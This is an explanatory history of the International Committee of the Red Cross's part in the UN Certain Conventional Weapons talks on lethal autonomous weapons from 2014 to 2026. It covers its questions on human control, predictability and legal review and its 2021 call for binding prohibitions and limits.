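# The Red Cross at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014–2025

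## The talks, the ICRC's part in them and its six questions of 2014

Autonomous weapon systems select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed whether international law should restrict these weapons, mainly in Geneva at meetings of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particular kinds of weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken part from the start. It is a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting and developing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The ICRC put questions to the states in 2014 and by 2021 was asking them for new binding rules. Its statements repeatedly address four matters: human control over the use of force, the legal review of new weapons, the predictability of what a weapon will do, and the form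 any new rules should take.

### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text covers membership and procedure, and the bans and restrictions are in protocols annexed to it. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The laser protocol of 1995 is the relevant precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them.

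Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how a new protocol is made. Any High Contracting Party (the treaty's term for a member state) may propose one. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree, he must convene a conference open to all states. That conference may adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and each state chooses whether to consent.

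In practice, the parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. The treaty does not use the word "consensus", and the rules of procedure refer back to Article 8 on how to take decisions. A single state can therefore stop a conference from adopting anything, even though a majority is enough to call one. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state can avoid new obligations without using its veto. Using the veto prevents the other parties from taking on those obligations within the CCW.

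This has happened more than once. At the 2006 Review Conference, Austria's delegate complained that five years of intensive work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had ended without a protocol, according to a United Nations record. At the 2021 Review Conference, Ireland objected that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2021). At the Review Conference of November 2026, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States and others opposed a mandate for that, and the conference did not grant one, according to a press report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).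 The 128 parties settled on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, which the Swiss foreign ministry called a significant step forward and campaigners called the lowest common denominator.

The argument for the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and the treaty's preamble stresses the wish to have "especially the militarily significant States" as members. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Brazil acknowledged this advantage at the 2024 meeting but added that it should not excuse indefinite delay.

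In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and three such meetings followed, in May 2014, in 2015 and in 2016. The chairs reported on their own responsibility, so their reports did not commit any state to anything. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. The Group first met in November 2017 and has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of its sessions. It reports to the yearly Meeting of High Contracting Parties, which also renews its mandate, or, about every five years, to the Review Conference. Since 2024 the Group's task has been to formulate, "by consensus", elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and its chair has kept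 a draft known as the rolling text.

### What the ICRC may do there

Only states make decisions at the talks. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) include a separate rule for the ICRC, which lets it take part as an observer in the deliberations of the conference and its subsidiary bodies so that states can draw on its expertise. Under the same rules, non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings, but they may speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invites them and the plenary approves. The ICRC can therefore address the meetings and submit working papers, as the ICRC (2025) did for the parties' meeting that year. It has no vote and its disagreement does not prevent a consensus, so it can influence decisions only by persuading states.

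States have mostly valued the ICRC's contribution. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), they recognised its "crucial role" and encouraged it to keep lending its expertise. But observers' rights rest on rules of procedure that the parties confirm by consensus, so a single state can put those rights in doubt. In November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the ICRC, and after a day of argument the parties held the whole meeting in informal mode. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, a report for a disarmament group that opposes the consensus rule, add that states settled the Group's new mandate behind closed doors. The ICRC still spoke in the informal sessions, but it was not present when states decided what the talks would cover for the next two years.

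### The law behind the questions

Three rules of IHL run through everything the ICRC has argued about these weapons.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, except for as long as a civilian takes a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if its incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
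- **Precautions in attack:** the parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, and must avoid incidental harm to them or at least keep it to a minimum.

Applying each rule requires a judgement that depends on the circumstances. Someone has to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or assess how much destroying an object would help the wider campaign.

Legal review comes before any of this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some states that are not party to the protocol also conduct such reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons, so the strength of the review depends on how well the state can test them.

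The Martens clause, as worded in the CCW's preamble, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience", where no treaty applies. Lawyers disagree about its legal effect. Some hold that a state must measure a new weapon against humanity and public conscience as part of its legal review. On this view, a weapon could satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions and still fail its review because a machine takes the decision to kill. Others read the clause only as a reminder that other law still applies where treaty law has a gap.

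### The March 2014 meeting and the definition

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in a 2011 report. From 26 to 28 March 2014, seven weeks before the first CCW meeting on the subject, it held an expert meeting in Geneva with 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, jurists and ethicists. The states included the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it, so the ICRC's summary (2014) mostly credits arguments to "one speaker" or "some participants".

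For the meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets". It used the term critical functions for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The definition covers any weapon with autonomy in those functions, even an otherwise crude one, but excludes a highly automated aircraft if a person remotely controls them.

Several weapons already in service therefore fall under the definition. Some loitering munitions search an area for radar installations and attack them with no further human input. Ship-defence and missile-defence systems pick out incoming rockets by themselves, while an operator watches and has a short time to override them. Some "sentry weapons" also have autonomous modes that can target people. The speakers who described these systems stressed that armed forces tightly restrict most of them, giving them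 narrow and often defensive tasks, using them against vehicles and objects more than people, and keeping them to simple surroundings such as the open sea.

The British delegation defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and no weapon of that kind existed. But the American definition was close to the ICRC's. Under the British definition, the talks concern a hypothetical future machine, which a state can renounce without giving up any weapon it has. The ICRC's definition includes weapons that armed forces already own and rely on, so there is better evidence to draw on, but a blanket prohibition is much harder to argue for.

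The ICRC relayed the results of the March meeting to the CCW on 13 May 2014. Its statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), contains a list of highlights from the meeting and six questions of the ICRC's own. The ICRC said the highlights were not meant to represent a "convergence of views".

There was little dispute on some points in the first part. Participants had no doubt that IHL, including the duty of legal review, applies to these weapons. They acknowledged that nobody could yet program a machine to make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require, and that this was unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. They also recognised that human control mattered, but were less clear about what "meaningful human control" would mean.

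They split over whether existing law is enough. The United Kingdom was among those who thought it was. Others wanted an explicit ban, or a new legal norm requiring and defining meaningful human control. Two speakers thought the technology could bring humanitarian gains if it ever became good enough, because a machine feels no fear or hatred and could take extra precautions, having no life to protect. Several participants answered that remotely operated weapons offer many of the same gains with a person still in charge. One participant argued that a weapon doing a simple task in a predictable place may well comply with IHL. Others replied that such limits would be hard to enforce, especially on non-state armed groups.

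So both a ban and a legally defined standard of control were already under discussion in March. The ICRC reported both without endorsing either.

### The six questions

The ICRC took a position on its first question, which was about scope. It wanted the talks to cover any weapon that can independently select and attack targets, because legal and ethical concerns "may also be raised" by systems built with current technology. In the firmest sentence of its statement, it then said the central issue was the potential absence of human control over the critical functions, and consequently over the use of force.

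The ICRC was more tentative about what meaningful human control is. It said there seemed to be general recognition that people must keep "some degree" of control, and asked whether the required level is the same in all circumstances and how states would put the concept into practice. It offered no definition, and the discussions in March help to explain why. One participant had doubted that supervision means much when the operator has very little time to intervene. American policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" but left "appropriate" undefined, on the grounds that what is appropriate may vary with the surroundings and the type of force.

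The ICRC offered its third question, on lessons from existing weapons, as a way out of this vagueness. States might learn which levels of autonomy they find acceptable, and in which circumstances, by examining the autonomous systems they already use. The ICRC also suggested that they share their legal reviews of those systems. Participants in March had listed the factors that armed forces weigh, including the type of target, the surroundings, the area over which the weapon can move, how long it operates and how people oversee it. In 2021 the ICRC recommended legal limits on several of these. The method has a weakness, though, because military practice shows what armed forces have tolerated mostly in defence against objects and away from civilians, and this is little guide to whether a mobile weapon would be acceptable in a town.

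On compliance with IHL, the ICRC suggested that the more freedom a weapon has to determine its own operations, the less predictable it may become. If its likely effects are unpredictable, engineers cannot adequately test it or verify its performance, and a state has no assurance that it will operate within the law. The ICRC asked how developing and deploying such a weapon could be lawful. Predictability therefore matters to legal review, because a review can be no more reliable than the testing behind it. Participants in March had pointed out that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems.

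One speaker in March had said outright that a weapon is unlawful if nobody can guarantee that it will comply with IHL in all circumstances. The ICRC raised this only as a question, perhaps because the standard is so demanding. Another participant had argued that reviewers should judge an autonomous weapon like any other, by the effects of its design and by its intended use. On that view, a fairly unintelligent system could pass review if its users kept it to predictable surroundings. The disagreement is over whether the law requires a guarantee or only reasonable confidence under stated conditions of use.

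The ICRC also asked whether autonomy is necessary. If armed forces can do the same task while people keep direct control of the critical functions, for instance by remote operation, then autonomy "may not be necessary, at least not in most circumstances". The qualification allows for cases that speakers had raised in March, such as an overwhelming attack that requires a faster response than a human can give, or a critical mission in which the enemy has jammed the communications link.

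The last question, "perhaps the fundamental question", was whether these weapons are morally acceptable, that is, compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC spoke of "a sense of deep discomfort" with any weapon that places the use of force beyond human control. It did not say whose discomfort this was or argue that the Martens clause forbids anything. Its announcement the day before had also left the question open, suggesting that everything may depend on whether the principles of humanity permit such weapons at all and, if so, under what conditions.

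None of the six questions contains a proposed rule. In that announcement, the ICRC called on states to do only one thing about the weapons themselves, which was to review their legality thoroughly, as it said the law already required for any new weapon. In 2015 it again declined to call for a ban.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2014) recorded that no country at the meeting vigorously defended autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke of their desirability. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported that meaningful human control emerged as the main common ground. The ICRC's statement had thus emphasized the point on which states were already closest to agreeing, though their agreement on it was also the least specific.

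### November 2014

Six months later the ICRC addressed the yearly Meeting of High Contracting Parties. On autonomous weapons, its statement, *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), mainly added views on how the talks should proceed. The ICRC urged states to extend the discussions into 2015. It wanted them to concentrate on current or foreseeable weapons that are "pushing the boundaries of human control" and to avoid unrealistic scenarios. This was a sharper position on scope than the one it took in May. It also spelled out that legal review applies to an existing weapon that a state modifies to give it more autonomy in its critical functions. This matters because autonomy may well be added to a weapon that has already passed its review.

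The ICRC's wording on control became looser. It now spoke of "meaningful or appropriate levels of human control or judgement", a phrase that could also cover the American formula, and hoped that the CCW would help work out where the boundaries lie. Predictability, military necessity and the Martens clause, all prominent in May, do not appear in the passage on autonomous weapons, although the ICRC asked states to consider human control from an ethical perspective too.

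The ICRC still proposed no rule on autonomous weapons. This is harder to attribute to institutional caution because, a few paragraphs earlier in the same speech, it had told states that "new rules are needed" to limit the indiscriminate effects of anti-vehicle mines. It was willing to ask the CCW for new law where it had concluded that existing law fell short. In 2014 it either had not reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons or was not ready to announce it.

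## From questions to limits on autonomy, 2015 to 2020

At the second CCW meeting of experts, in April 2015, the ICRC said it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium" on autonomous weapons. In its statement, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), it asked states to consider the legal and ethical issues before developing or deploying the weapons further, and to work out what makes human control meaningful or adequate. It was blunter about the technology than in 2014, saying it had "serious doubts" that these weapons could comply with IHL outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", a phrase it was still using in 2019.

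In its position paper, the ICRC (2021) wrote that since 2015 it had been calling on states to "urgently establish internationally agreed limits". It does appear to have first asked for limits in 2015, but in milder terms than these. Its April statement contained no such request. The earliest appears to be in a speech six months later to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, *Weapons* (2015), in which the ICRC encouraged states to turn to "fixing limits on autonomy in the critical functions" of weapons. It did not specify whether states should agree these limits together or each fix its own. In a report published the same month, the ICRC asked more vaguely for "concrete steps to prevent the loss of human control". At the yearly CCW meeting in November, it asked for attention to legal review and did not mention limits on autonomy.

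States still disagreed over the term "meaningful human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015), the United States told the November meeting that the concept was "too narrow" and amounted to a ban, and Israel found it vague. Article 36, a British campaign group, replied that states that insist people will always control their weapons should be able to explain how. The ICRC avoided the dispute by using several adjectives ("meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective") and focused on what control would consist of.

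In April 2016 the ICRC urged the CCW's parties to agree, at that December's Review Conference, that further work should determine where the limits on autonomy "should lie".

### Predictability, and a choice of approach

A month earlier the ICRC had held a second expert meeting, at Versoix near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 independent experts. Its summary, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), records a long discussion of predictability. One speaker proposed treating a weapon as potentially "unlawfully autonomous" if nobody can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL. Weapons already in service tend to be predictable because their users restrict how they are used. Another speaker described C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and a commander decides when to switch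 it on and can stop it at any time. A speaker said there had been no reports of "collateral-damage" incidents in eleven years.

It was harder to say how anyone could predict what a weapon that adapts would do. One speaker thought programmers could let such a weapon learn in some functions and strictly limit it in others. But the same speaker pointed out that a ground robot with tight limits on what it may attack and complete freedom to choose its route could cause harm by driving through a village.

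In a paper for the April meeting, the ICRC (2016) wrote that a stationary system may be predictable enough to use lawfully if it does one task, against a limited type of target, for a short time and in uncluttered surroundings. The conclusion "may be very different" for a mobile system that has several tasks and varied targets and operates for a long time in cluttered surroundings. Yet greater mobility is one of the reasons armed forces want autonomy.

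The ICRC then set out three approaches open to states. They could strengthen their national legal reviews. They could define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as the weapons that cause legal or ethical problems, and limit those. Or they could work out what human control is required by IHL and ethics, and derive the limits from that. The ICRC preferred to start from human control and improve legal reviews as well. It thought that starting from a definition might lead to the same limits, but there was already broad agreement on the need for control, whereas participants at Versoix were still arguing about definitions.

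### Why the law itself limits autonomy

At the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts, in November 2017, the ICRC argued that existing law already restricts how autonomous a weapon may be. The argument in its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is compressed, and the ICRC supplied some of the intermediate reasoning over the next three years. In full it goes roughly like this:

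1. The rules on the conduct of hostilities bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. These people cannot transfer their obligations, or their accountability, to a machine.
2. To follow the rules they must make judgements about the particular attack: whether the target is a military objective, how much harm to civilians they should expect, and whether anything has changed. They must make these judgements reasonably close in time to the strike, as the ICRC (2019) later added.
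3. They can do this only if they can foresee the weapon's effects and limit them.
4. An autonomous weapon makes this harder, because its surroundings trigger the strike. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.
5. Attackers must therefore keep at least a minimum level of control, and a weapon that leaves them less than this is too autonomous to use lawfully.

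Few states would dispute the starting point, since the Group affirmed in 2019 that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The main question is whether a judgement made when the weapon is activated is enough. A commander who switches on C-RAM has in effect judged a series of attacks in advance, and the ICRC accepted that a reviewer might find such a system acceptable. So the argument shows that there is a limit and that the time between the human judgement and the strike matters, but not where the limit is. The United States could accept most of the reasoning and still maintain, as it did in March 2019, that existing law applies and that the technology might reduce civilian casualties.

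The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made a different criticism on the ICRC's own blog in August 2018. She thought that discussions of meaningful human control focused too narrowly on the operator and the weapon at the time of use, and assumed that people already control weapons in current operations. If much of the judgement happens earlier, when staff plan an operation and choose targets, a rule about operators could fail to cover it.

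### The elements of control

In November 2017 the ICRC named predictability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and operational restrictions as the key elements of human control. It added that the operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. In March 2019 the ICRC examined these elements in detail and openly acknowledged their weaknesses.

- Supervision means watching the target area as well as the weapon, with a working link and enough time to cancel the attack. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel if the target proves not to be a military objective or the harm to civilians would be excessive. But autonomy may itself make cancelling unfeasible, which a state could treat as an excuse. The ICRC's answer was that using a weapon nobody can call off would probably be unlawful wherever circumstances are reasonably likely to change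 enough to make the attack unlawful. Supervisors may also trust the machine too much.
- Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what effects will result. Reliability is knowledge of how consistently it will work as intended. The ICRC could not say how much of either the law demands, and asked states for their views.
- Operational restrictions cover the task, the type of target, the surroundings, the duration and the area. They make the outcome more predictable, but the ICRC thought they would be enough by themselves only in "the narrowest of circumstances", because most battlefields change too much.

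The ICRC had a separate concern about machine learning, and held a round table on the technology in June 2018. The resulting ICRC working paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes between predictability in the broad sense, where a user can predict the outcome, and in the narrow sense, where the user knows the process by which the system carries out its task. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense too, because users often cannot find out how the software reached its output.

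In March 2019 the ICRC concluded that weapons are unlawful if their software sets its own goals or keeps learning after deployment. It reasoned that such weapons are inherently unpredictable and beyond human control, because any judgement the user made on activation becomes invalid once the weapon changes. This is convincing for a weapon that changes how it picks targets, but less so for one that only learns to steer better. The speaker at Versoix had this kind of distinction in mind. The ICRC was less clear about software that a state trains beforehand and then freezes. It called any weapon "unpredictable by design" unlawful and discussed machine learning under that heading, but then said only that this "would raise concerns in all situations".

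### The ethical argument and weapons that target people

The legal argument is less conclusive for attacks on enemy soldiers who are neither wounded nor surrendering, because they are lawful targets. If a machine could reliably recognise such soldiers in a place without civilians, there would be little reason under IHL to forbid it. The ICRC thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program this, since a person can be a lawful target one moment and protected the next, but doubts about technology are a weak basis for a permanent rule.

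In August 2017 the ICRC convened 14 independent experts to consider the ethics separately. Its report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), concentrated on the objections that better technology would not remove. These objections start from what the user decides. The user of a remote-controlled weapon decides to attack a specific armoured vehicle, on a specific street corner, at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of a target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon strikes whatever matches the description within those limits.

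The ICRC argued that this weakens human agency, because the user no longer intends each specific attack. It compared the weapon to a landmine, whose user knows where it is but not who will set it off. A person who finds a lawful target can still decide not to fire, but the machine attacks once a target matches the description. Moral responsibility becomes diffuse for the same reason, even if a commander can still be held legally accountable. The remaining objection, based on dignity, is that it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

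These concerns are most acute when the target is a person, and they apply even to combatants whom the law allows an attacker to kill, so the ICRC went further on ethical grounds than it had on legal ones. It concluded that the concerns might go as far as "precluding the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapon systems". It repeated this to the Group the same month in *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, adding that ethics might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the risk to human life. As far as the ICRC knew, the sentry guns in service still needed a person's remote authorisation to fire, so armed forces would lose little by giving up anti-personnel autonomous systems.

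Supporters of autonomous weapons judge them by results, arguing that fewer civilians will die if the weapons are more precise than people. The ICRC answered that such claims lack supporting evidence and depend on context, while the loss of dignity is a more universal concern. It is right about the evidence, but its appeal to universality seems weaker, since a concern can arise everywhere and still count for less than civilian lives if evidence showed that the weapons saved them. The ICRC also acknowledged disagreement over when a decision has effectively passed to a machine. A rule about the type of target partly avoids this problem, because it is usually easier to establish that a weapon was designed for use against people than to measure how much agency its user retains.

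An ethical limit of this kind would need states to adopt it. The ICRC noted the dispute over the legal effect of the Martens clause and did not base its argument on either reading.

### The two designs of March 2019

By November 2018 the ICRC was telling the press that a weapon should not make its own "decision" about whom to kill. It wanted the Group's next mandate to focus on the type and degree of human control that law and ethics require. In March 2019 it considered how states might write such a requirement (ICRC, 2019).

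One proposal before the Group was to ban "fully autonomous weapon systems", meaning weapons that are unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space. The ICRC agreed that these would almost certainly be unlawful already. But many states had said they had no intention of developing them, so the ICRC wanted a standard that would also apply to current and emerging weapons. It raised two possibilities, both as questions. States could require direct or remote human control over all weapons, which would generally exclude autonomous ones, and allow specific exceptions. Or they could require meaningful, effective or substantive control over all weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, and add specific prohibitions.

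The ICRC did not work through examples, but the practical differences would probably be as follows.

| Weapon | Direct control, with exceptions | Meaningful control, with prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a ship | Allowed only if states write an exception, which they very likely would | Allowed while people supervise it and can switch it off |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Needs an exception, or an operator who approves each strike | Allowed within limits on area, time and surroundings |
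| Gun that selects and fires at people | Excluded, unless states make an exception | Allowed under sufficient control, unless states prohibit it |
| Weapon that goes on learning after deployment | Excluded, unless states make an exception | Excluded, because its user lacks control |

The designs differ mainly in who has to win agreement, which matters a great deal in a forum that works by consensus. If direct control is the rule, a state that wants a new autonomous weapon must persuade the others to add an exception. If autonomy is allowed under conditions, it is the states objecting to a weapon that need the others to agree to a prohibition.

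The second design also depends heavily on how strictly "meaningful" is defined. The ICRC asked whether operators must know in advance, "with a high degree of certainty", which target the weapon will strike and when. But its 2018 ethics report had said that the user of an autonomous weapon, by definition, does not know this. Requiring such knowledge would therefore make the second design about as restrictive as the first. In 2021 the ICRC recommended combining prohibitions with limits, which is closer to the second design.

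### What legal review can do

In April 2015, as in 2014, the ICRC asked states to share their legal reviews of existing weapons. That October it pointed out that a review is accurate only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable enough. In April 2016 it asked how reviewers assess predictability and reliability, and what level of each is necessary.

Autonomy also changes what reviewers have to examine. With most weapons, they can leave the choice of each target to the soldiers using the weapon. The ICRC argued that where the weapon takes over the targeting, reviewers must be very confident, before anyone uses it, that it can select and attack targets in compliance with IHL. The ICRC also noted that few states carry out reviews at all.

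Many delegations nevertheless wanted to build on legal review. At the Group's session of 26 March 2019, they proposed a compendium of good practice, a checklist and annual reporting, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). One delegation warned that algorithms may produce different results in different surroundings. The next day the ICRC welcomed the interest in legal reviews but said that reviews were "not a substitute" for internationally agreed limits.

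Its two questions from 2016 help to explain why. The law sets no minimum level of predictability, so each state chooses its own minimum and judges its own weapons against it. States could bring these standards closer together by sharing good practice, but none would have to follow it. Reviewers also apply the law as it stands, so unless they treat the Martens clause as binding, they have no reason to reject a weapon that is objectionable only on ethical grounds.

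### Limits without a settled form

The ICRC told the yearly CCW meeting in November 2019 that limits were necessary both on types of autonomous weapons and on the situations in which armed forces use them. Its statement, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), still left states to decide whether these limits should be "policies, standards or new legally binding rules". It asked whether weapons designed to use force against people are legally and ethically acceptable, whether weapons designed for use against objects are acceptable where civilians are at risk, and what limits should address unpredictability. These questions were much closer to possible rules than those of 2014. For instance, a state that answered no to the first would in effect support a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

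Meanwhile, the ICRC had been working with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on what control means in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which followed a workshop in June 2019, sorted control measures into three types. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, tasks and effects, limit when and where it operates, and allow for deactivation. Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. Controls through human-machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

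Predictability was one of the elements of control in 2017, but it is not among these measures. Boulanin and colleagues treated unpredictability as inherent in autonomous weapons and the controls as ways to reduce or compensate for it. They thought the law requires "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and the ability to limit them. This test is easier to meet than the one the ICRC suggested in March 2019, because a commander defending a base can be reasonably certain of the effects without knowing which rocket will arrive or when.

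The four authors, one of whom had prepared the ICRC's ethics report, wrote in their own names and did not want to prejudge the states' choice of policy. They were more guarded than the ICRC had been in 2018 about weapons that target people, writing only that ethical considerations "may demand additional constraints". They recommended that states clarify where IHL already constrains autonomous weapons and where new rules, standards or guidance may be needed. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC proposed the same three types of control as its own basis for internationally agreed limits.

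## The 2021 recommendation of new binding rules and its defence

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, told diplomats at a virtual briefing that limits on autonomous weapons should take the form of "new legally binding rules". Until then the ICRC had left states to choose between law, policy standards and shared practice. Maurer, in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, gave two reasons for choosing law: to clarify how existing rules constrain these weapons, and to add to those rules where they fall short, particularly on ethics. He sent the audience a position paper straight afterwards, with a longer background paper. The recommendation has three parts:

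1. A ban on autonomous weapon systems whose design or manner of use means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on autonomous weapon systems "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Regulation of the design and use of all the others, through a combination of
   - limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
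   - limits on how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon may operate
   - limits on the situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians or civilian objects
   - requirements for human-machine interaction, so that people can supervise the weapon effectively and can intervene and deactivate it in time.

### Predictability as a test for prohibition

The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on existing law. Customary IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in normal or expected use nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. In its background paper, the ICRC (2021) argued that an autonomous weapon falls into this class if the people responsible for it could not "reasonably anticipate what would trigger" a strike, because they could not then limit its effects. They also could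 not explain afterwards why it hit a particular person or object, which would make it hard to hold anyone to account.

The 2021 wording is less demanding than the ICRC's March 2019 suggestion that operators might have to know the specific target in advance. It requires users to know what kind of thing will trigger the weapon and what the effects will be. A missile-defence gun on a warship would presumably meet this requirement.

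The ICRC was also more precise about machine learning. It objected to weapons whose functioning is opaque, either because of the software techniques or because the weapon changes during use "in a way that affects the use of force". This objection seems not to cover a weapon that only learns to steer better, a case that had been unclear in 2019. Software that a state trains and then freezes before use is still a problem, because it can be just as opaque. The ICRC wrote that machine learning makes it "extremely difficult" for people to understand, predict and explain how a weapon functions, wherever they use it. Read strictly, the ban would cover most weapons that recognise their targets with machine learning, but a looser reading would let a state test such a weapon extensively and declare that it understood the effects sufficiently.

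The ban would help most with legal review, because the proposed wording would give reviewers a common question to answer before anyone uses the weapon. But each state would still decide what is sufficient, and the ICRC proposed no outside check. In a working paper that November, the ICRC added that the duty to review weapons also follows from the general obligation to ensure respect for IHL. On that view, the duty binds even states that never joined Additional Protocol I.

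### Weapons that target people

The ICRC defended its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons on both ethical and legal grounds, putting ethics first. In 2018 it had written that ethical concerns might "perhaps" preclude these weapons, and it now dropped the qualification. Its argument from agency, responsibility and dignity was otherwise much the same. The ICRC acknowledged that people who object to algorithms deciding who dies do not always specify whether they would rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. Its proposed ban covers only direct targeting, so an autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank with the crew inside.

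The legal argument is about the target profile, the generalised description that triggers a strike. The ICRC did not think a profile could standardise the many ways in which civilians take part in fighting and soldiers surrender or react to wounds. A person's status can also change between the launch and the strike, which makes the commander's judgement out of date. The ICRC therefore found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations. Because this conclusion leaves open the possibility of a lawful use, the case for an absolute ban has to rest on the ethical argument.

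The ICRC also said that the ban reflected current practice. As far as it knew, the only autonomous weapons that armed forces were using against people were anti-personnel landmines. It admitted that this could change quickly. Manufacturers had already offered sentry guns that fire without a person's authorisation, and a software upgrade or a new doctrine would be enough to make the remote-controlled ones in service do the same.

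Some doubt soon arose about the practice itself. A week after the briefing, the campaign group Article 36 published *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, which quoted a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel had written that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating forces, and that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The passage weakens the ICRC's appeal to practice, although it does not establish that any of these systems selected a person by itself.

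### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

The ICRC based the limits in the third part on both law and ethics. A commander's judgement at launch is more likely to become outdated if the weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with more strikes or in busier surroundings. Since 2017, the ICRC's legal argument had been weakest on whether a judgement made at activation is enough. In 2021 it answered, in effect, that such a judgement can be enough if rules keep the circumstances from changing much before a strike. The ethical concern is that people also die through machine processes when the weapon hits them accidentally or incidentally.

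The restriction to military objectives by nature follows this reasoning. A naval vessel, a military radar or an incoming rocket is military in itself, and its legal status is relatively stable. A building or an ordinary vehicle becomes a military objective only if the enemy uses it for military action. A sensor that matches shapes cannot distinguish a lorry in military use from an identical civilian one in the same street, or detect that the enemy has stopped using a lorry between the weapon's launch and its strike.

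This would be new law, since IHL allows attacks on a civilian lorry while the enemy is using it for military action. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the proposal to restrict targets to military objects and exclude people divided the Group in 2021. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported it, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed its legal feasibility. The absence of this restriction from existing law is a weak objection to a proposal for new law, but a state could reasonably ask why it should give up targets it may lawfully attack. The ICRC had left room for compromise by introducing the restriction with "such as". In August 2026 it was still asking for the restriction and the ban on targeting people (ICRC, 2026).

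The ICRC took all four kinds of limit from military practice, as it had suggested in 2014 that states do. It expected armed forces to relax their present restrictions and move towards mobile weapons that carry out many strikes in towns with less supervision. Its proposal would make their current practices obligatory before those practices changed.

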